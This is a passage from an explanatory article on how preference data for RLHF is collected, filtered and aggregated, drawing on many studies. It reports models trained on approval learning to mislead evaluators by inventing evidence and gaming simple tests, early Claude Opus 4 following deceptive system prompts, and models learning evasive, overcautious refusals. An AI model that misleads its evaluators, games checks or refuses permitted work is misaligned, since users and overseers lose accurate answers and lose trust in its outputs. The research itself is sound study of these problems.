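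Another 50 pairs with the same mixture would not change those numbers. Suppose the developer instead adds 50 pairs in which the shorter answer is the accurate one. "Prefer longer" now fits 90 of 150 labels, or 60%, and the reward for length falls to ln(90/60), about 0.4 points. The short answer that looks right now wins by 1 point. The improvement comes entirely from the choice of pairs, since all the labels were already correct.

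The developer will only collect those 50 pairs if they already suspect length, and other confusions are harder to anticipate. Movva and colleagues used a tool that finds recurring differences between paired answers and checks which ones predict the labels. They found that answers emphasising sustainability in Community Alignment had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, after allowing for length.

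When Movva and colleagues read the examples, these suggested that raters rejected answers about sustainability because the topic had nothing to do with the prompts. Someone planning a birthday party may reasonably reject an answer that keeps mentioning recyclable plates. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The way the project generated its answers may also have contributed, because a model instructed to express diverse values has to do so even when the question doesn't call for any.

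These labels are probably right for the prompts that raters saw. But a reward model could learn the broader rule and also mark down environmental advice when a user asks how to cut a factory's emissions. Movva and colleagues raise this risk but do not show a trained model doing it. A developer could guard against it by adding prompts where sustainability matters, each with one answer that addresses sustainability and one that doesn't.

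They noticed a similar pattern in Anthropic's 2022 preference data, where answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower than direct ones. Raters were sensible to prefer a direct answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from their choices never to admit doubt. There is some evidence of harm in this case, since earlier research found that training on this dataset makes models more overconfident.

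### How Anthropic's red-teaming data left out good replies

The Anthropic dataset had a larger gap in its treatment of harmful requests. Bai and colleagues collected about 44,000 comparisons through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) explains that at each turn the worker saw two possible answers and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that answer.

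Choosing the worse of two answers gives the same information as choosing the better one, so the labels were sound. But each new pair of answers followed the more harmful of the previous two, so the conversations got steadily worse. The models could learn what to avoid from this data, but Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might be like.

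Suppose a user asks for help robbing a bank, and a rater is shown one answer that begins to plan the robbery and another that says "I can't answer that." Any sensible rater will mark the first as more harmful. Bai and colleagues would have preferred a reply that explained why the request was harmful and perhaps tried to talk the user out of it, which they compared to what a hostage negotiator does. If raters aren't shown such a reply, the flat refusal will be rated better, and a model needs little skill to produce it beyond recognising a harmful request.

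Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything even mildly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores were already close to the top of the range in the comparison data, and the reward model had few examples there that distinguished a good reply from an evasive one.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic gave a slightly different explanation for the evasiveness, that crowdworkers had rewarded it. The two explanations are compatible, because raters reward evasiveness when they correctly mark an evasive answer as less harmful than a dangerous one. We can't tell from these labels whether raters would have chosen a better reply, because they rarely saw one.

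The researchers had asked workers to pick the more harmful answer because this was a good way to explore the model's weaknesses fully. They partly repaired the model by using a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also planned to collect new data in which workers chose the best reply. But in early trials, workers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour sometimes got confused and made mistakes when they also had to pick the least harmful answer.

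### A missing dataset in Claude 4

Gaps can also appear in the prompts. Anthropic reported one in its system card for Claude 4 (2025), which describes its pre-release tests of the models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 often carried out clearly harmful instructions if these came in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role. They complied in almost every case in one group of tests, where the system prompt contained instructions to deceive users, for example by selling them sham medical products through an advice app.

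The same model normally had a strong aversion to harmful uses, but this did not carry over to this kind of prompt. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts.

The company thought the omission was only one cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to the model's training. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the problem came from the missing data. They also can't tell whether that dataset contained comparisons or example answers. On the tests with deceptive apps, the final version returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. An audit of the labels in the other datasets would not have found the fault, because the relevant prompts were missing from all of them.

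### Why feedback on the model's own answers helps

A reward model learns from answers roughly as good as the language model could write when the developer collected them. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers that score higher than almost anything in that data, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and that their language models improved less, as judged by raters, than the scores predicted.

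On-policy data gives the reward model comparisons between the kinds of answers the policy now produces. Bai and colleagues showed raters answers from their latest policies roughly every week for about five weeks, then retrained the reward model and the policy on the old and new comparisons together. To check that any improvement didn't come only from having more data, they also did two training runs with about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only answers from the original model. The other used equal shares of answers from the original model, answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from the newly trained policies. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

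This is good evidence for refreshing the data, but weaker evidence for using only data from the current model, because the mixture was more varied as well as newer. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their raters had improved during the project. One drawback of refreshing is that the newest comparisons were harder to predict. Their final reward model predicted raters' choices correctly on 67% of them, compared with 74% of the original ones, as one would expect if good answers are harder to tell apart.

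*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, tested the source of the answers more directly. It trained the model EuroLLM-9B on comparisons of the model's own answers, then repeated the process with answers from another model, aya-3B, keeping everything else fixed. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own answers, but with aya's it never gained more than 1.7 points and often stayed flat or got slightly worse. The study concludes that the origin of the answers matters more than their quality, although aya-3B is a much smaller model and weaker answers might explain part of the gap.

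Standard tests can miss a mismatch. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that models that were off-policy or had trained on unfamiliar prompts did well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several finished answers, but lagged when used for PPO. A plausible reason is that picking from finished answers only requires ranking them, whereas PPO trains the policy to find whatever scores highest, including answers the reward model has never had to judge.

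A model's own answers are not always the most useful, however. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared them with a fixed set of answers from a pool of other models. An automatic judge labelled both kinds, and a benchmark measured how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. The gains in win rate, in percentage points, were:

| Model being trained | Fixed answers from other models | The model's own answers |
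|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, after a round on fixed answers | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on the fixed set, while Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own. After a round of training on the fixed set, Zephyr also did far better with its own answers. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs diverse examples to learn roughly what the judge prefers, and then high-quality examples close to what it now writes.

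That fits the argument about measurable preferences. If a weak model never writes a good answer, comparing its own attempts can't show that the judge would prefer one. But the experiment used no human raters and also measured success automatically, so the exact ratios may not carry over to human feedback.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Lambert points out that a model can learn from a well-labelled comparison even when every answer to the prompt is wrong, because "chosen" means only better than the alternatives.

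More surprisingly, a model may be able to learn from answers worse than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a public preference dataset and removed all answers from models about as good as Llama 3 or better. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average score across eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but training it on the remaining preference pairs with DPO raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5. They argue that the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair, which they call the delta, can help a model improve even when both answers are poor.

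Geng and colleagues got a larger gain with Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. The original preference data used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and having GPT-4o score those answers cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with pairs of answers from two small Qwen models, always labelling the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The starting version of Tülu averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, about the same as the larger Qwen. It averaged 63.4 after training on the Qwen pairs, compared with 63.0 after training on the original data. Even pairs from Qwen models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, both much weaker than Tülu, raised its average by 2.1 points.

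Nobody had read the answers to make these labels, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them. Replacing them with GPT-4o's own labels gave an average of 62.9, no better than before. These imperfect labels on informative pairs worked well, unlike the perfect labels on poorly chosen pairs in the length example.

A difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers isn't always enough to improve a model. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version, even though all three Qwen models were strong. Geng and colleagues found that the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training, and they suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour.

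Pan and colleagues disagree about what matters most in a pair. In their experiments, better chosen answers consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also derive a formula for where DPO ends up if it fits the data perfectly:

π(y|x) ∝ (π_chosen(y|x) / π_rejected(y|x))^(1/β) · π₀(y|x)

It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a ratio raised to the power 1/β. The ratio is how common the answer is among the chosen answers divided by how common it is among the rejected ones. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, the starting model's probabilities cancel, leaving π_chosen, so the policy imitates the chosen answers. This is one of their reasons for thinking a model is unlikely to become much better than the answers it learns to prefer. A smaller β exaggerates the difference between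 chosen and rejected answers. When β is 0.1, an answer twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its probability multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, relative to an answer equally common in both.

The two sets of results agree more than their main findings suggest, because Geng and colleagues also found that very weak chosen answers limited the gains. But once the chosen answers were about as good as the model's own, improving them further helped little, which is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement Pan and colleagues found. The studies used different models and data, and neither establishes the point at which better chosen answers stop helping much.

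In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in a Llama model's answers, which averaged 5.9 each. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two. Afterward it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they trained it to imitate the three-heading answers instead, it averaged 4.4.

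No training answer had close to 81 headings. The model had generalised from three headings being better than two to more headings being better, and the labels fitted both rules equally well. A developer who wants three headings and no more would also need pairs in which an answer with three headings beats one with eight.

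## What raters can judge, and how they work

A well-chosen pair of answers is useful only if the rater has a view about it and can tell which answer is better. The labelling page records a click either way, so raters who don't care which of two greetings is friendlier, can't follow the code they are judging, or have run out of time all produce labels that look just like considered judgements.

### What agreement between raters can show

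Developers usually check labels by measuring how often two people choose the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar rate, 72%, across their training data. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Bai's team had picked crowdworkers mainly for writing sophisticated and varied conversations, assuming that good writers would also be good judges, and had not filtered them on agreement.

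A rate of 72.6% is compatible with very different behaviour. Suppose every pair has a better answer, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

This comes to 72.6% when p is about 0.84. Most labels are then right, and collecting more labels for each pair would correct many of the errors. Suppose instead that raters all agree on 45% of the pairs and have no opinion on the other 55%, where they click at random. They would agree on 45% + 27.5% = 72.5% of pairs, which is almost the same rate, but extra labels wouldn't help with the pairs they labeled at random.

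High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels. Raters who share a shortcut will agree, as OpenAI's raters seem to have done in 2019 when they rewarded copied sentences. Stiennon's researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them spot errors, or the less confident person may have given way, and either would raise the agreement rate.

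Some published figures look much better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of about 40,000 comparisons with an agreement score of 0.89. The score is a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale from −3 (first answer much better) to +3 (second answer much better), with no zero. The researchers then kept the three judgements closest to each other, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points. If five raters answered +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, the researchers would keep the first three and record a clear preference for the second answer.

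This filtering can produce a high kappa by itself. If three raters judged each pair by rolling a die, the rule would drop 72% of the pairs, and kappa on the rest would be about 0.8. Nvidia's raters certainly did not judge at random, and Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control. But a kappa of 0.89 is hard to interpret without knowing the share of pairs that the rule removed.

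Ordinary crowdworkers can agree far less. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI assistants support human agency, 468 online workers assessed 900 answers in a study that included attention checks. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32 on alpha, another coefficient where 0 means chance. The researchers read cases where the workers and an AI judge disagreed, and tended to side with the AI. They suggested that the workers may have lacked subject knowledge or spent too little time on each task.

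### Asking the same person twice

Two raters may disagree only because they have different tastes. Asking one rater the same question twice removes that explanation.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own judgments. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

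These people judged answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what the user meant, as paid raters often do. Some of their changes were mild, because switching to "about the same" counted as a change. With 75 judgements from ten people, the 68% could easily be off by 10 points or more, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Still, if paid raters are similarly inconsistent, a good part of the disagreement between them doesn't come from differences in taste.

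It isn't obvious whether developers should keep weak preferences. The memory study left out slight preferences when training and testing its reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that similar filters generally made their reward model less accurate. Labels that raters were less sure of were less useful than confident ones, but including them still helped, and leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement didn't help. A label that is right 60% of the time still carries some information, and thousands of them carry a lot if the errors are random.

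### Scores with no preference behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out whether labels reflect preferences at all before refining how they combine those labels. The argument starts from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave practically unrelated answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Later researchers concluded that people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that results change a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

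Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact comes from the task or how the rater does it, such as a misread answer. A genuine preference reflects what the rater values, and usually stays the same when the rater is asked again.

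They illustrate the types with PRISM, whose participants scored models' answers out of 100. In 44 cases, the same person had scored an identical answer from the same model to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified each case by hand:

| Type | Cases | An example of conflicting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
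| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or discount non-attitudes, ask better questions where raters are constructing preferences, fix the task where it produces artefacts, and train on the genuine preferences. They also describe a problem that repeating questions won't reveal. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will answer consistently while judging different qualities.

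The hand classification can't show how common each type is, because it covers only scores that had already conflicted. The researchers acknowledge that it also depends heavily on their judgement. They called the greeting a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain the scores. The rater may instead have been careless with the scale, or bored.

To estimate how common inconsistency is, they compared the scores each person gave to similar items and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent, or 19.9%. The rate was higher in the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), at 240 of 673 pairs, or 35.7%. In that dataset, 100 people scored 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful).

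Both rates include differences that a careful rater could defend. Only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. In the others, the person had scored two different replies, and one may have been better. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful. By their counts, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies came from raters who, as intended, scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

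The remaining three pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each equivalent. In 16.7% of responses, the two scores still differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's output while suppressing its automatic shutdown. This rater seems to have reacted to the wording, but raters as a group also scored the first prompt about 15 points higher, and some may have reasonably thought that maximising output sounded more like an engineering goal.

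Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters change the verdict on a prompt. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also scored harm about 13 points higher on average, which suggests the inconsistency isn't just random noise around a shared opinion.

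The 18.6% is hard to reconcile with the counts in the paper's appendix. Seventeen verdicts changed when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent half. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%, and the two counts together make 18.7%. Unless the analysis covered fewer prompts, dropping the less consistent raters probably changed about one verdict in nine. Many of those verdicts were also easy to change, because Li and colleagues filled PluriHarms with borderline cases, aiming to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

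In this analysis, a rater counts as consistent if their scores vary less within a theme, such as self-harm, than in random groups of their own scores. Someone who scores every prompt about self-harm near 90 therefore looks consistent, while someone who distinguishes a worried question from a request for instructions may not. This may partly explain why the consistent raters seemed stricter. Most raters' scores did vary less within themes than in random groups, so the scores were far from arbitrary.

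A few careless raters can't explain these inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and the type of content. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent. Ordinary raters may still have lost interest in dull items. For a developer, the difference between being bored and having no opinion matters less than it might seem, since neither kind of rater provides a useful label for a greeting.

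Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on existing statistical methods to handle the problem. They say that averaging won't remove errors that lean in one direction, and that a single estimate of how noisy a rater is can't distinguish a rater with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording. The second argument is more convincing than the first, which relies on the questionable measure of consistency.

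Their data also differs from most RLHF preference data, which consists of comparisons. Both datasets used scores out of 100, which people apply unevenly. The rater who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might have chosen it over a rude reply every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They didn't train a model on filtered labels, and they leave open whether doing so would improve it.

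Developers could cheaply check how stable their labels are by having raters judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify people who answer almost at random but not to explain why they do. If 10,000 labels cost $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 bill.

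### Whether stress changes a rater's choices

Raters may also judge differently when they are tired or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain, perhaps from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user and keep comforting them before offering any advice.

If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and that raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the recorded preference for that answer rises by f × δ. With a fifth of the labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and the reward model would score the comforting answer about 0.12 points higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, because it is part of the average.

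Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also resemble each other, which makes any shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics, in which the effective number of independent raters is

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of raters, n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is only 48.

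These numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence from people who compare answers. They argue from documented strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who often work under similar arrangements. Their most direct prediction is that raters will favor validating answers more as they see more distressing material. Only companies and vendors have the records to test this, but those records might be enough. A vendor could use timestamps and rater IDs to check whether choices drift during a shift or after a run of disturbing prompts.

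In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues ran a simple check for slow drift in their raters' standards. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model, and the raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant. This is mildly reassuring, but the raters were a small group comparing summaries of Reddit posts, with researchers available to answer questions, so the result may not extend to a large workforce reading about self-harm.

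### When wrong answers are convincing

A rater may have a stable preference for the better answer and still be unable to recognise it. Suppose the owner of the craft-box business gets this confident answer: "Your costs come to $26 a box, so you need to charge just $1 more to break even." A rater who doesn't add $22 and $9 will probably believe it, and may prefer it to a correct answer that sounds less certain.

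*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this effect by generating answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters found it harder to spot errors in the more assertive answers, and they also preferred those answers. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underrepresented factual mistakes and inconsistency. The study found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models disproportionately assertive. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but raters can apply such an instruction only when they notice the falsehood.

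Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a model trains on judgements like these. They used two tasks where the right answer was known. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, far more than most people can read in that time. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

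The reading task used two reward models. One had trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about these passages. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest of the available tests. The researchers chose this because evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. RLHF made evaluators more likely to accept the model's work, but barely made the work more accurate:

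| Task and reward | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted its answer 41.0% of the time before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage, and made arguments that were consistent but untrue. Their programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write, while failing others.

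A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and concluded that major bugs could explain much of the effect. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, so it could rarely learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

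They then repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so missing text wasn't the only reason for the original result.

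Chandna and colleagues also published a reply from the original authors, who said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people who don't have time to check a long source. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. The comparison with hurried people is partly fair, but a hurried person can at least look up a quotation, which this reward model could not do.

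The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations or the task-specific training. They found some truncation in the programming task too, but said they would be somewhat surprised if it accounted for most of the effect there. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strongly this happens in a normal setup.

The dispute affects the evaluators' performance before RLHF less. They had the full passage and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, yet they were wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two answers. Labels collected this way would be a poor guide to accuracy even if the training code were flawless.

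### Time, training and pay

Many raters work under time limits without Wen's bonuses for accuracy. For the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, members of the union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and conducted 15 interviews. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time thought the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. Asked about training, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one of the ways workers lack control over their work.

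The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three more hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid when no tasks were available.

The survey is small, comes from a union that campaigns on these issues, and covers other jobs such as rating search results. It measures how accurate workers think they are, so it can't show how many labels were wrong. But it describes conditions in which the errors that Wen and colleagues found would be likely. A rater with four minutes to assess an answer that takes ten minutes to check has to rely on something quicker to judge, such as how confident or well organised the answer looks.

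The employer may also influence labels less obviously. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters managed by one vendor, Scale AI, most often recorded a clear preference for one answer, while the ratings from another vendor, Translated, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements. But the two groups worked on different material, and Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers.

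### Contractors who use AI or choose badly on purpose

Some raters use AI to make their judgements. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox obtained internal instructions that forbid using AI, and Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, confirmed that its contracts prohibit language models and that it removes anyone it catches using one.

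The evidence for the dismissals is also fairly good. Two contractors told Cox that people had been dismissed for using AI, and one who admitted using it shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned the "authenticity" of their work. How common AI use is remains much less clear. One contractor said they saw it "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, but this is one person's impression.

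The report of deliberate sabotage comes from one anonymous source, a contractor who has worked for several AI companies. The contractor told Cox that they either choose answers at random or purposely pick the worst one. They weren't sure it made much difference, because so many other people rate the same prompts.

Arithmetic supports that doubt. Suppose honest raters choose the better answer 90% of the time, which means a score gap of about 2.2 points. If one label in a hundred came from someone who reversed their choices, the rate would fall to 89.2% and the gap to 2.1. Careless raters could do more damage because there could be more of them. If one label in ten were a random click, the rate would fall to 86% and the gap to 1.8, though the better answer would still score higher.

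Secret use of AI could be worse than either, because raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge matched participants' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and automatic evaluators chose answers that used personal memories substantially more often than the participants did. Raters who copied such a judge's labels would train a model to bring up personal details more often than users want. They would also agree with each other, so a developer who selected raters for high agreement might keep the cheaters.

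Reviewers therefore look for other signs, such as repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and work finished very quickly. The instructions Cox obtained describe AI-detection software as unreliable and tell reviewers not to use it, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Reviewers are not allowed to tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide, but this secrecy also makes a false accusation harder to answer.

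Most of these signs appear only in written critiques. If a contractor asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks that answer, the reviewer has little evidence except the time taken. A fast click might mean the contractor used AI, or only that they were trying to keep up with a time estimate.

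## How disagreeing raters become one score

Even honest, careful raters disagree, but a reward model gives each answer only one score. Developers have to settle the disagreement, and they often do so in processing steps that look clerical.

### From several judgements to one label

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Nvidia dataset that used the same −3 to +3 scale as HelpSteer3-Preference and also kept the three closest grades for each pair.

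Suppose four raters compare the craft-box answers and give −3, +1, +1 and +2, where negative numbers favour the flattering answer A. Nvidia's procedure drops the −3 and rounds the average of the other three to +1, or "B is slightly better". Standard Bradley–Terry training then ignores the strength of the preference, so the final label is just "B preferred", with no record that one rater thought A was much better. Other developers take a majority vote, which has the same effect. Lambert says almost everyone reduces graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" for training.

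Nvidia dropped the 10% of tasks where even the closest grades were too far apart, along with pairs whose average grade rounded to zero. This filtering raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, from 0.489 to 0.878. It improved the data if raters disagreed because some were careless, but if they had different tastes, it removed the evidence of those differences.

Each grade already combines several criteria. A rater who finds one answer warmer and the other more accurate has to weigh warmth against accuracy and report only the result. That result can hide factual errors, which affected raters' overall scores much less than refusals did in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. A developer who wanted to give accuracy more weight couldn't tell from the overall scores how accurate each answer was.

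Nvidia's raters also scored each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The separate scores didn't by themselves produce a better reward model. A model trained to predict all five got 92.4 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs, while one trained on helpfulness alone got 93.0. Separate scores are still useful to a developer who wants to decide how much each quality counts.

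### Ratings or rankings

Ziegler and colleagues switched from scores to comparisons partly because raters used the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one rater gave the lowest or highest score to 10% of items and another to 81%. But unlike comparisons, ratings can show that both answers are bad.

HelpSteer2-Preference made a fair test possible because it has ratings and comparisons for the same answers. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench:

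| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" judgment counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. With that change, comparisons did about as well as ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information raters gave. The differences in results are small enough that chance may explain some of them, but the finding gives developers a good reason to keep data on how strongly raters preferred a response.

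The test may understate the difference between the formats, because Nvidia's raters scored both answers just before comparing them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons independently and found that the two disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. That figure includes milder disagreements, where one format gave a tie and the other a preference.

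In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label the same pairs using ratings and comparisons at different times. A person's ratings and comparisons matched exactly 60% of the time and favoured opposite answers only 12% of the time. In the remaining cases, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. Raters agreed with each other about equally often in both formats. However, only about a quarter of the items that strongly divided them in one format also did so in the other, so much of the disagreement depended on how the researchers asked the question.

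The feedback format can also affect which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues used AI labels to train one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, and had each pick the best of several answers. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the comparison-trained system beat the original model by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained system beat it by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the comparison-trained system won by 4 points and the ratings-trained system by 5. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may overestimate the improvement.

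### How preference learning counts votes

Suppose a user asks whether to leave their job, and the model writes three answers. Answer a gives a clear recommendation, b lays out the reasons for and against, and c is a clumsier version of b. The raters disagree: 55% rank them a, b, c, while the other 45% dislike being told what to do and rank them b, c, a.

A majority of raters prefers answer a to each of the other answers. But if the developer collects every comparison equally often and trains on all the labels, answer b gets the highest score.

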